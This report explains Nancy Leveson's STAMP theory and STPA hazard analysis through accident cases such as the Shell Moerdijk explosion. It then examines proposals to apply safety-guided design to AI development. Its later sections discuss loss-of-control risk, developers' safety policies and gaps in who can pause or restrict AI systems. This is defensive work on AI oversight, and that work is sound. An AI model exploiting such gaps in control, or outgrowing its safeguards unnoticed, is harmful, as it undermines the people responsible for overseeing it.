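# Leveson's safety-guided design and its proposed use in AI development

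## Leveson's account of accidents and the STPA method

Safety-guided design is a way of engineering dangerous systems in which designers analyse the hazards of each decision as they make it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studies accidents in systems that rely heavily on software, such as aircraft, spacecraft and chemical plants. She set out the practice in *Engineering a Safer World* (MIT Press, 2012). It is based on STAMP, her theory of why accidents happen, and STPA, a method of hazard analysis that follows from the theory. Aviation, defence and car companies use STPA widely, and some writers on AI have proposed that AI developers adopt safety-guided design.

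### Accidents as chains of failures

Most of the standard tools of safety engineering are fifty to seventy years old and are based on the idea that an accident is a chain of events. A part breaks or a person makes a mistake, which causes something else to go wrong, and so on until someone gets hurt. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, give the example of a tank. Moisture corrodes the metal, the weakened metal gives way under pressure, and the fragments injure people nearby. If accidents work like this, engineers can prevent them by breaking the chain with stronger metal, a barrier, a backup or a checklist. They can also estimate the probability of each link and combine the estimates into a probability for the whole chain.

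That arithmetic holds only if the parts operate independently, behave in the system as they do alone, and have no feedback loops among them. Leveson and Thomas accept that older electromechanical machines came close enough to meeting these conditions. Software does not, because it neither wears out nor stops at random. It does what its programmers wrote, and harm comes when those instructions are wrong for the situation.

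One of the handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to cut the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs produced a false signal in those sensors. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements didn't mention it. According to Leveson and Thomas, the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface, even though no part had broken.

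In her 2026 paper *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson presents her theory as an extension of the older view. She accepts that parts fail and that engineers have to guard against this, but she rejects the assumption that a system is safe once its parts are reliable.

### The Shell Moerdijk explosion

The main case in that paper is an explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, on 3 June 2014. Operators were restarting a unit with two reactors after replacing the catalyst, a bed of pellets that speeds up the intended reaction. Before resuming production, they had to run liquid ethylbenzene over the pellets and warm up the unit. Everyone involved believed that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst.

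The timing comes from *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015), the official report by the Dutch accident investigator, the Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid. Heating began at 20:56. The panel operator, who ran the unit from the control room, thought the temperature was climbing too slowly and added more heat at about 21:30. By then the flows of nitrogen and ethylbenzene were too weak to wet all the pellets. In the dry patches, ethylbenzene began to react with the catalyst at around 90°C, with no liquid to carry the heat away. The hot spots set off a further reaction that released gas.

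At 22:16 the liquid rose too high in one of the vessels that separate gas from liquid. An automatic protection closed the outlet to the flare, which burns off surplus gas. This kept liquid out of the flare, as intended, but also trapped the gas. The liquid soon fell back, but the outlet had to be reopened by hand. The operator had done this earlier in the evening but did not do it this time. Pressure rose slowly to 7.8 bar by 22:45, then quickly exceeded what the reactor could withstand. The relief valves could not release the gas fast enough because the designers had ruled out a runaway reaction and had not sized the valves for one. The reactor exploded at 22:48, and a separation vessel exploded twenty seconds later. The blast and burning pellets injured two people, and debris landed 800 metres away.

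Leveson concludes that the protection devices worked as designed and that the design was wrong. Her longer study of the accident, *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, written for a European exercise in comparing methods of accident analysis, also finds that no physical control failed before the vessels burst. But it adds that not all the safety equipment worked as expected, and that investigators could not explain why the gas discharge system reset after the first high-level alarm but not after the second. A malfunction therefore remains possible, and Leveson suggests that someone should examine the software.

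A safeguard against liquid that also shuts in gas is a bad design whether or not a reset works, and so is a relief system too small for the reaction. *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure* (Marsh, 2023), a one-page summary for process engineers, lists both flaws under inadequate design, but also counts the operator's failure to reopen the vent among the critical factors.

### Safety as control

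STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as a matter of control. An accident happens when the people, machines and institutions around a process do not keep its behaviour within safe limits. This can result from a broken part, unsafe interactions between working parts, bad procedures or weak oversight. Leveson calls safety an emergent property because it arises from how the parts interact, so nobody can tell whether a valve is safe without knowing the plant around it.

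In Leveson's theory, a *loss* is an outcome that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable. At Moerdijk, the losses were the injuries and the wrecked unit. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions in its environment. Leveson names two for the plant: exposure of workers or the public to toxic chemicals, and an explosion or fire. She distinguishes hazards from losses because designers control only some of the conditions that turn a hazard into a loss. Shell's engineers could not control the wind that carried the smoke over the neighbouring water, but they had some control over the reactor. A *safety constraint* is a condition on the system's behaviour that must hold to keep the system out of a hazardous state. For the explosion, the central constraint is that the chemicals stay under control at all times, so that no reaction runs away.

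A *controller* is a person, organisation or machine that issues commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The panel operator and the automated process control system were both controllers. Shell had configured the automated system for normal production, and it gave almost no help during a restart. Managers who assign staff and approve procedures are also controllers, as are government inspectors.

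Every controller acts on a *process model*, its internal picture of the state of what it controls. In a person this is a mental model, and in software it may be a few variables. Leveson attributes much of the Moerdijk accident to process models that did not match the plant. The operators thought the fluctuating readings and frequent alarms were normal for a restart, as they had been before. They also thought the unit was warming too slowly. Their screens showed temperatures but not how fast they were rising, and the reactors had too few sensors to detect the hot spots. The original design data limited heating to 30°C an hour, but the work instructions omitted this limit, so the operator, his team leader and a process engineer had settled on 50°C an hour.

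The most damaging error was made at a higher level. In 1977 Shell had heated ethylbenzene to 130°C with the catalyst it then used and seen no reaction. According to the Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid, Shell ran no such test after 1979, although it later changed the catalyst, and it learned too little from an earlier incident at a sister plant in Nanhai, China. The Onderzoeksraad also judges that the operators were wrong to let the process continue once it had passed critical limits. Leveson lists much the same actions but asks why they seemed sensible at the time. Neither the operator nor the team leader had started this unit after a catalyst change before, and even the company's safety engineers thought a runaway reaction impossible. Her question is more useful to a designer because it leads to things a designer can change: the display, the sensors, the instructions and the testing of new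 catalysts.

The *control structure* is the hierarchy of controllers, commands and feedback that enforces the safety constraints. Leveson's diagram for Moerdijk puts Dutch regulators and Shell's global management at the top, then the plant's executives, its safety and operations managers, the operators and the process control system, with the chemical process at the bottom. She worked only from the published report, and says that her detailed version almost certainly does not match Shell's real organisation.

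### The four steps of STPA

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, turns this theory into a procedure. The Moerdijk accident can illustrate its steps, but Leveson studied it afterwards, using a companion method called CAST, so the case does not show that an analyst would have spotted the danger beforehand.

Step 1 defines the purpose of the analysis. The stakeholders list the losses they want to prevent, and the analysts then write down the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas require each hazard to describe a state of the whole system, such as an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground, rather than a component failure such as "brake failure". They also rule out the word "unsafe", because the hazard should specify what unsafe means. Seven to ten hazards are usually enough. Each hazard is then inverted to give a constraint, such as that the aircraft must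 keep a minimum distance from other objects.

In Step 2, analysts model the control structure as a diagram in which commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. The diagram shows what controllers can communicate to one another, not how they are physically connected, and it does not assume that commands are obeyed. Analysts can begin with a few boxes and add detail as the design develops. They assign each controller responsibilities, identify the information it needs to carry them out, and derive the required feedback from that. For example, a controller that must pulse an aircraft's brakes in a skid needs a measurement such as wheel speed to detect the skid. This step often reveals gaps, such as a controller with authority over something it cannot observe.

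In step 3, analysts look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four types, and Leveson and Thomas call the list provably complete. The brake examples in the table below are theirs, and the plant examples draw on Leveson, who does not sort them by type.

| Type of unsafe control action | Automatic aircraft brakes | Moerdijk restart |
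|---|---|---|
| Not giving the command | No braking on landing, although the system is armed | The operator does not reopen the gas outlet |
| Giving the command | Braking during a normal take-off | The operator adds heat while the temperature is climbing steeply |
| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking starts too late after touchdown | Heating starts after only 45 minutes of wetting |
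| Stopping it too soon or applying it too long | Braking stops before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | Heating continues after the process has passed critical limits |

The context in each entry explains why the command is unsafe. Braking, for example, is dangerous here only because it happens during a normal take-off. At this step, analysts must state the actual condition of the system, not what the controller believes it to be, because mistaken beliefs are causes and belong to the next step. They also may not remove an entry because a safeguard would catch the error. STPA is a worst-case analysis, and the safeguard may not work or may not suit the situation. Analysts then turn each unsafe control action into a constraint on its controller. For example, the automatic brakes must not engage during a normal take-off.

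In Step 4, analysts build loss scenarios, which are causal accounts of how things could go wrong. Some explain why a controller would issue an unsafe command or withhold a necessary one. The controller may break down, its decision rules may be faulty, another controller may give it a bad instruction, or its process model may be wrong. For example, an aircraft's automatic brakes can fail to engage on landing because the wheels skim over a wet runway without spinning properly, so the controller registers the aircraft as still in the air. A broken wheel sensor would have the same effect, and analysts record both scenarios.

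The remaining scenarios concern commands that are correct but go wrong on the way to the process or have the wrong effect there. In the Moerdijk fire, for example, explosions disabled the remotely operated valves for containing the plant's chemicals, so no command from the control room could have closed them. Engineers use the finished scenarios to derive requirements, design changes and test cases.

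The numbering of STPA's steps differs between Leveson's books. In *Engineering a Safer World*, step 1 finds the hazardous control actions and step 2 finds their causes. These correspond to steps 3 and 4 of the handbook. In the older numbering, the hazards and the control structure must be defined before step 1.

### How developers make a learned model

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters that training has adjusted, not from hand-written rules. Its developers begin by collecting data, such as text, images or records of past decisions, and choosing an objective, a formula that scores how well the model is doing. A language model may be scored on how accurately it predicts the next word of a text. In reinforcement learning, where the model tries out actions and learns from the results, the scoring formula is called the reward function. (Engineers often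 call an objective that they want to minimise a "loss", a term unrelated to Leveson's use of the word.) At the start the parameters are usually random numbers and the output is useless. A training algorithm works out which small changes to the parameters would improve the score, makes them, and repeats this many times. Large models have billions of parameters, and developers often train them in several stages with different data and objectives. They then test the model on tasks that they kept out of the training data, and either release it or train it further.

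## How safety-guided design works, and the evidence for it

Engineers usually analyse a system's hazards after they have made the main design decisions. They can use STPA this way, but by then the design is hard to change, so they usually add barriers and protection devices instead. Leveson considers these additions more expensive and much less effective than building safety in from the beginning. In safety-guided design, engineers use STPA earlier, to choose between designs.

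### The procedure

The designers begin as in any STPA analysis, by listing the hazards and turning them into safety constraints. The ninth chapter of Leveson's book then gives four steps:

1. Try to eliminate each hazard from the basic concept.
2. If a hazard cannot be eliminated, look for ways to control it at the level of the whole system.
3. Draw up a control structure and decide which controller is responsible for enforcing each constraint.
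4. Refine the constraints and the design in parallel.

Most of the work happens in the last step, when the designers use STPA to find unsafe control actions and their causes in the current design, then change the design to prevent them. A change can create new hazards, so they analyse the new version in the same way and continue until they have eliminated, mitigated or controlled every hazardous scenario they have found.

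*An Approach to Design for Safety in Complex Systems* (Dulac and Leveson, 2004) illustrates the order of preference with a toxic chemical called DMES. The best solution is to replace it with a harmless one. Failing that, sensors and alarms can keep people away while a machine is injecting it. A vacuum system can lower its concentration in the air, which makes any exposure less harmful, and an emergency plan can provide medical care for anyone exposed.

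### The tile robot

Leveson's main example is a robot for servicing the Space Shuttle, adapted from a research project at Carnegie Mellon University. About 17,000 heat-resistant tiles covered the underside of each Shuttle. The tiles were 95% air by volume and could absorb enough rain to affect the launch, so workers waterproofed each one by injecting it with a chemical called DMES. This took about 240 hours per Shuttle, and the workers had to wear heavy suits and respirators. The robot's task was to inject the DMES and inspect the tiles for damage.

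The robot had to work in a hangar crowded with people, cables and the stands that held up the Shuttle. It had to fit through doors 1.1 metres wide, be no longer than 2.5 metres, and reach tiles up to 4 metres above the floor. Leveson starts with a provisional design in which a mobile base carries an arm. Because many of the hazards involve movement, the design has a human operator share control of movement with the automation, which handles the other tasks alone.

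Dulac and Leveson list seven hazards for the robot, including collisions, fire, human contact with DMES and inadequate protection of the Shuttle from heat. At this stage designers can rank hazards by severity but not by likelihood, because nobody can estimate how often a machine will go wrong before it has a design.

Leveson works through the hazard of the robot's base becoming unstable and tipping over. A very heavy base would eliminate this hazard, but it would do more harm if it hit someone, and workers would struggle to push it out of the way in an emergency. A long, wide base would also be stable, but the base has to be narrow enough to fit through the door. In her example, a length of 2.5 metres stops the robot tipping forwards or backwards, but it can still tip sideways.

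Leveson therefore considers stabiliser legs, which extend sideways while the arm is in use and retract before the base moves. The legs create two more specific hazards: the arm may reach out before they are fully extended, and the base may move while they are still out. The original design has no controller for the legs, so she assigns them to the robot's movement controller. She then checks the commands to the legs and arm for the four types of unsafe control action.

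| Command | Not given | Given | Given at the wrong time | Stopped too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend legs | The arm reaches out without support | The legs come out while the base is moving | The legs come out after the arm has started to move | The legs stop short of full extension |
| Retract legs | The base moves with its legs out | The legs retract while the arm is extended | The legs retract before the arm is fully stowed | The base moves with its legs partly out |
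| Extend arm | No tipping, but the robot may miss a tile | The arm reaches out while the legs are in | The arm reaches out before the legs are fully extended | No tipping, but the robot may miss a tile |

Each entry that involves tipping or moving with the legs out leads to a constraint. For example, the leg controller must not retract the legs until the arm is fully stowed, and the arm controller must not extend the arm until the legs are fully out. Designers might enforce these constraints with a physical interlock or an operating procedure. To meet its constraint, the arm controller also needs feedback that the legs are fully extended.

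The analysts then ask how the robot could violate the constraints even with this logic in place. Dulac and Leveson describe two cases. In the first, an object blocks the legs, but the controller's process model lists them as extended because the motors have run, so the arm moves. In the second, the robot shuts down in an emergency and workers retract the legs by hand to push it aside. If the process model still lists the legs as extended after the restart, the arm may move without support.

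Shared control of movement also means that the operator may retract the legs by mistake while the robot is working automatically. Dulac and Leveson suggest that in automatic mode the robot should ignore all the operator's commands except an emergency stop and an explicit switch to manual control. Designers would have to analyse this rule too, because it delays an operator who has a good reason to intervene.

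Dulac and Leveson call their analysis "nowhere near exhaustive" because it covers only one hazard. It shows how analysis can influence a design, but it is a teaching example rather than a trial of the method on a robot that someone later built.

### Rules for automated controllers

Many causes of unsafe commands recur across systems, so Leveson also gives general design rules. She has in mind software whose responses engineers specify in advance, unlike those of a learned model.

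An automated controller should be deterministic, always behaving the same way given the same input in the same state. It should have a response to every input its sensors can detect, whenever the input arrives, since a radar may report a target even after it has been ordered to shut down. The controller also needs a response to values outside the expected range and to missing signals. Without a time limit, a computer will wait indefinitely for a sensor that has stopped working.

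Feedback should confirm that a command had its intended effect, not just that it arrived. Leveson describes an explosion in a US Air Force system after an operator sent a command to open a relief valve. Lights on the control board indicated that the valve had opened, so the operator did not open the backup valve. The relief valve had stayed shut, but the circuit for the lights detected only the signal sent to it. An earlier safety analysis had assumed that the two valves were unlikely to fail together, but had ignored possible mistakes in the wiring design.

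When a system starts up or restarts, its process model should mark the state of the equipment as "unknown" until new feedback arrives. The controller also needs instructions for what to do in the meantime. In the tile robot, the arm would have to stay still until a sensor confirmed the position of the legs, which would prevent the restart accident.

A command that increases danger, such as arming a weapon, should require more than one input, and any fault should block it. There should be several ways to trigger a command that makes the system safer. Commands should also expire. During a test of a B-1A bomber, an engineer in the cockpit gave the command to close the weapons bay door while a mechanic had it locked open for maintenance. The command stayed active for several hours, and when the lock came off, the door closed and killed the mechanic.

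Messages that check whether equipment is working should not resemble real data. In June 1980, US commanders twice received false warnings of a nuclear attack. The warning system continually sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and a faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Engineers later removed the missile counts from the test messages.

### Recording the reasons for decisions

An engineer who doesn't know the reasons for a safe design may later change it and make it unsafe. In *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, the tenth chapter of her book, Leveson recommends recording those reasons in an *intent specification*. This contains the same information as any detailed specification but organises it so that engineers can trace each decision to the goal or hazard behind it.

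An intent specification has seven levels, which cover the project plan, the system's purpose, its design principles, its architecture, the design of its components, their physical form or code, and the system's operation. The purpose level includes the hazards and high-level constraints, and links connect them to the decisions that depend on them. For example, an engineer who wanted to remove the tile robot's leg sensor could follow the links back to the tipping hazard. Designers can work on all the levels at once, and a text editor with hyperlinks is enough for most of the work.

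The specification also records the assumptions that the safety analysis depends on. Leveson argues that the original hazard analysis at Moerdijk could have provided a warning indicator that checked for changes in the catalyst.

### The argument for starting early

Leveson argues for starting early mainly because designs are harder to change later. Engineers could once finish a simple machine, analyse it and fix the problems they found. Systems today may contain millions of lines of software, and changing one part of a finished design is likely to cause problems elsewhere. Many of the faults are in the requirements, and correcting these late is so expensive that it can make a project fail.

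This puts pressure on the people who check the system not to find anything serious. According to Leveson, they often end up trying to show that the system is safe, or at least that its problems do not require a major redesign. Her example is a British Nimrod military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The official report concluded that the safety work had focused on showing that the aircraft was safe when it should have looked for dangerous features.

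*Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles* (Rising and Leveson, 2018) cites an estimate by Frola and Miller that 70% to 80% of safety-related design decisions are made at the concept stage. Engineers traditionally produce the first fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause an accident, for the preliminary design review. On this estimate, only 20% to 30% of those decisions remain by then. The paper also presents a curve in which the cost of a safety correction rises exponentially over the life of a project.

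These are good reasons to look for hazards early, but they do not show how many hazards engineers can find at that stage. Leveson acknowledges that early analysis has to be very general because so little of the design exists. STPA is also not the only method for early analysis. Rising and Leveson accept that engineers can analyse failures of a system's basic functions early on, but say they seldom do. Engineers also carry out preliminary hazard analyses of concepts using experience with similar systems, though that experience is less helpful when the design is new.

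### Comparisons with older methods

The best-known early use of STPA was a safety assessment of the US Ballistic Missile Defense System, which combined radars, interceptors and command systems that different programmes had developed separately. Pereira, Lee and Howard describe the assessment in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (2006). They based their procedure on Leveson's technique. Pereira was the system's safety officer at the Missile Defense Agency, and Lee and Howard worked for Safeware Engineering Corporation.

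One example is a fictional interceptor system whose software allows a launch only while it is tracking at least one active target. Operators choose what makes a target inactive, such as a confirmed interception or a period without radar contact. If they switch off all these options, old targets remain active indefinitely. A mistaken "weapons free" command could then prepare the launch station to fire with no real threat present, even though every part was working as intended.

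Pereira and colleagues report that the assessment gave managers a sound basis for decisions about risk, but they do not say how many hazards it found. Rising and Leveson make stronger claims. They write that two people completed the analysis in three months and found every cause the previous analysis had identified, along with so many new problems that the agency needed six months to fix them. This is impressive for a small team, but the assessment came late in development, which Pereira and colleagues say left less freedom to change the design.

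A more direct comparison involves Japan's H-II Transfer Vehicle, an uncrewed spacecraft that carried cargo to the International Space Station. Its engineers had already used fault trees to meet NASA's safety requirements. In *Hazard Analysis of Complex Spacecraft Using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2014), Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues report that STPA found all the hazardous scenarios in the fault trees, plus additional causes. According to Rising and Leveson, these causes included crew mistakes, delayed activation commands and wrong instructions from the ground.

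Japan Manned Space Systems Corporation sponsored the study by Ishimatsu and colleagues, who included Leveson, other MIT researchers and Japanese partners. In an earlier paper on the project, *Modeling and Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, they say that STPA can guide design from an early stage, but that this analysis was done after the fact. A longer list of causes is also hard to interpret. When Leveson compared STPA with a less formal risk analysis at NASA, she noted that NASA's staff might have considered the additional risks and discarded them.

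The fertiliser plant comparison goes further by checking the results against a real accident. Leveson calls this study, by Jamal and colleagues (2022), the most scientific comparison with HAZOP. In a HAZOP, a team examines a plant for deviations from normal operation, such as a pipe with no flow. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team had examined its carbon dioxide removal system and produced 436 actions. The team missed the need to close a seal gas supply valve when a reactor called the methanator shut down, and this omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

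A separate team then applied STPA without knowing about the fire, using only information from before the plant opened. The team could ask questions about the system, but the answers also had to come from material that predated the accident. Leveson reports that the team identified the causes of the accident and the necessary corrections. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, spent less than half as much time and knew the plant less well.

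These precautions make it the strongest of the comparisons, but the choice of case favoured STPA. The researchers selected a plant where HAZOP had already missed a cause of an accident, so HAZOP could not do better than STPA on that accident. A fairer test would also include accidents chosen without regard to what either method had found. John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, appears to have co-written the study, so it was not fully independent either. Leveson says there have been very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, and that many published ones compared expert HAZOP teams with people who had little experience of STPA.

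### Whether starting early makes systems safer

All these studies applied STPA to systems that already had a design. They compared the hazards that different methods found, and they give some evidence that STPA reveals software and human problems that older methods miss. They did not test whether engineers build safer systems when they use STPA from the first concept.

Researchers could test that by giving similar teams the same system to design, with some using STPA from the start and others using it only on the finished design. Because serious accidents are rare, the researchers would probably have to compare the hazards left in the final designs and the cost of late changes. No published study appears to have done this.

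The examples of early use do not provide such a comparison. Rising and Leveson report that Japan's space agency used STPA to evaluate the safety-guided design of a vehicle for returning crews to Earth, after finding fault trees unhelpful at the concept stage. They also mention a project by MIT and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to design a mission to an outer planet. Their own demonstration covers a hypothetical small rocket, its launch safety system and the propulsion of its upper stage.

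## The case for developing AI systems this way

Leveson designed her method for systems whose behaviour engineers specify, but several researchers now argue that AI developers should use it too. The argument has four premises:

1. Safety belongs to the whole system in which people use an AI model, not to the model alone.
2. The options for removing a hazard narrow as developers make design decisions.
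3. AI developers mostly assess safety after they have trained a model.
4. Developers can apply Leveson's method to AI.

Together these imply that developers should start analysing hazards before they train a model, while the results can still change what they build.

### Safety beyond the model

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applies seven lessons from Leveson's book to AI. Many of his examples are accidents or scandals involving automated systems.

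| Leveson's lesson | Dobbe's application to AI |
|---|---|
| Reliable parts do not guarantee safety, and a safe system can have unreliable parts | Correcting the bias in a model that predicts crime does not stop biased policing, and the resulting arrest records may train the next model |
| An accident involves the whole system of people and machines | In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the car could not recognise a truck crossing its path, and its design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods |
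| Probabilities are not always the best way to understand risk | Training makes bad outputs less likely, but does not identify the dangerous situations or protect anyone in them |
| An operator's mistake is a product of the working environment | A test driver was looking at her phone when an Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, but investigators also criticised Uber's oversight of its drivers |
| Reliable software can still be unsafe | Developers of large language models struggle to set safety requirements for them |
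| Systems drift towards higher risk | Organisations need audits, accident investigations and reporting systems to notice the drift |
| Blame gets in the way of safety | Staff need to feel safe when they report problems |

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) uses the point about reliability to criticise the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of AI risks by 96 experts. The report defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe argues that a system can be unsafe even when its outputs are correct, as when someone uses accurate facial recognition to marginalise a group of people. A system can also be safe when its outputs are sometimes wrong. For example, pilots use imperfect weather forecasts, but they also receive live measurements and train for sudden changes.

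Leveson also expects AI to worsen the problems that operators in industrial plants already have with automation. Operators used to control equipment directly by following set procedures. Now they mostly supervise automation, which takes more judgement, and they make mistakes when they are confused about the state of the system. Her point is about the people who will work with AI, not about how models are trained.

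This premise is difficult to apply to a general-purpose model because the model is used in many different systems. The same model may help a student with an essay and a doctor with a diagnosis, and its developer cannot analyse every use. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that many safety-critical services should use simpler models or other solutions.

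A less drastic answer is to analyse one use at a time. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon did this for tools that generate images from text in *From Silos to Systems* (2024). They found that "use" of such a tool was too vague to analyse, so they narrowed it to making and sharing a piece of work, such as a storyboard for a video. People can then use the prompt, the safety filter and the decision to publish to control the hazard of spreading false or harmful pictures.

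Some dangers also depend heavily on what the model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the risk policy of the company that makes the Claude models, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. The model itself has that ability, but whether anyone can misuse it also depends on who has access, which requests the filters block and how well the company guards the model against theft. Anthropic's planned protections cover all three. The premise therefore holds, as long as it does not lead developers to neglect the model itself. Dobbe does not neglect it either, since he wants developers to derive the requirements for a model from those for the whole system.

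### Fewer options later

Leveson argues for starting safety work early mainly because a finished design is hard to change. This reason can seem less relevant to AI, because developers can retrain a model or filter its outputs without rebuilding any hardware.

Dobbe draws on what Leveson calls the *curse of flexibility*. Software has few physical limits, so engineers keep adding to it until it is too complex for anyone to understand. Commercial pressure also encourages them to patch problems when they should rethink the design. Dobbe considers large generative models the extreme case, since even their developers do not understand how they work internally. When other companies build products on such a model, its developers are also further removed from the people who know the setting where it will operate.

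A filter added at the end reduces a risk but does not eliminate the hazard. In Dobbe's view, nobody can rule out unsafe outputs from these models. The remaining choices are to design the rest of the system so that an unsafe output does no damage, or to reconsider using the model. Both are easier early on. For example, a hospital can drop a planned diagnostic model more easily than one its doctors already rely on.

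In safety-guided design, designers first try to eliminate each hazard. With AI, the surest way may be to avoid using a learned model for the task. In his 2022 chapter, Dobbe suggests that system safety could help people decide whether an AI system is a good idea in the first place.

Dobbe gives reasons to expect late changes to be difficult, but no figures for how their cost grows. The estimates in Rising and Leveson's paper on space launch vehicles may not apply to software that a company updates often. The premise that late changes are difficult is therefore more plausible for decisions such as whether to use AI and how much access to give it than for every detail of a model.

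### What developers' safety policies require

Leading AI companies publish policies on severe risks. The original idea was to set conditions before training. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by one of the people who proposed such policies in 2023, describes a company declaring it unsafe to train a model with certain abilities until the company has certain protections. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic similarly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

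Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what the company expects to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) says in its history of the policy that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate.

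The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports describing its models' abilities, the threats they pose and the protections in place. The company must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks of training or deploying the models. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

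Much of this process concerns models that already exist. The thresholds describe what a model can do, and the Risk Reports cover Anthropic's models at the time of publication. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections it will then need. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it could not use its techniques to confidently establish the safety margin that an earlier policy required for larger models.

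OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is also organised around abilities. It tracks three areas, including biology and chemistry, in which advanced models could create risks of severe harm. OpenAI (2026) still calls it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Developers also do some safety work during training. OpenAI says it builds for safety at every step. Anthropic uses a public constitution to shape its models and plans to look for training data and processes that conflict with that constitution. The third premise is too strong if it means that developers ignore safety until training ends. It is more accurate as a claim about what their formal risk assessments emphasize.

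Even a strict condition on training governs only whether a company goes ahead. In safety-guided design, the company would also use the hazards to choose the data, the objective and the access it gives the model.

Developers can write some safety constraints before they know what a model will be able to do, even if they cannot yet analyse its hazards. For example, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, propose that a company's safeguards must always match the actual abilities and autonomy of the model it is using. If the model outgrows them, the company must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

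A company could adopt this rule before training, but it would need good measurements to follow it. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like.

### Trials of the method on AI

Dobbe warned in 2022 that it would be naive to expect Leveson's strategies to transfer easily to AI. AI is so flexible, and can go wrong in so many ways, that engineers will find it hard to draw up good process models and control structures, though several groups have since tried.

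Rismani, Dobbe and colleagues applied STPA to a Dutch statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian system that uses reinforcement learning to set insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They learned about the systems from publications and from people who develop or use such tools. For the insulin system, this included monthly meetings over eight months. They turned their experience into a guide called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

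PHASE keeps the four steps of STPA but changes some of their content. Analysts consider social harms, such as a loss of privacy or creative diversity, alongside injuries and deaths. They draw system boundaries around data collection, model development and model use, because developers control their data and design choices but not what the model learns.

A component can also change roles. The sepsis warning is advice if doctors are free to ignore it, but a controller if the hospital requires them to follow it. When analysts look for causes, PHASE has them also consider cases in which retraining, updates or new uses change a system's abilities faster than anyone adapts the safeguards.

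The sepsis case shows how this differs from testing a model alone. A model could pass an accuracy audit, yet a doctor who misunderstood an alarm might still make the wrong diagnosis. Analysts can trace such an error to missing data, a weakness in the model, the doctor's misunderstanding or a combination of these, and then identify who can correct it.

The researchers checked the hazards they found against the literature and with experts. They did not test whether PHASE finds more hazards than another method or leads to safer designs. None of their cases involved agentic AI, which can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. They say the analysis takes time and expertise, and that its results depend on the analysts' values and assumptions.

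Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, come closer to safety-guided design because they used hazards to invent new controllers. Their example is a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With help from a language model, they listed 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. They say they would not otherwise have anticipated some of the problems on the list, such as sending hikers into ecologically sensitive areas.

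They then designed controllers for three of the hazards, including the lack of a central way to monitor the chatbot. When they analysed the new design, they saw that nothing ensured an operator would regularly check the monitoring dashboard. They added automatic alerts, a procedure for reducing false alarms, and a person to check each month that the operator was doing the job. This is a small example of the cycle of design and analysis that Leveson recommends.

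This kind of analysis can easily grow large. Leveson and Thomas consider seven to ten hazards enough for most analyses, but Hong and colleagues still had 50 for a simple chatbot after merging some of them. This was partly because they counted minor disappointments, such as a lack of personalised advice, as losses. They found that the analysis quickly became unmanageable without technical support. Language models can help, but Hong and colleagues warn that developers might rely on them too much. They also cite interviews in which developers were reluctant to add hazard analysis to fast, exploratory work.

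Carlucci and colleagues studied the organisation around a model. They used STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a related method for the stage when engineers have only a written concept of how a system will operate. AI companies do not publish such a concept, so the researchers wrote one for a generic developer, based on the published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other company reports, and legislation. They then checked it for missing controllers, unclear responsibilities and poor coordination.

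They found four control actions that nobody was named to carry out:

- maintaining the policy on access
- assessing catastrophic risks and producing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting AI activity
- reporting incidents

The sources also named a controller with the authority to expand deployment temporarily before an audit, but none with the authority to reduce it. They did not specify who writes the rules enforced by four technical safeguards, including the restricted environments in which AI agents run. Designers who followed Leveson's procedure would have to settle such questions when they drew up the control structure, so that in an emergency people would know who has the power to pause.

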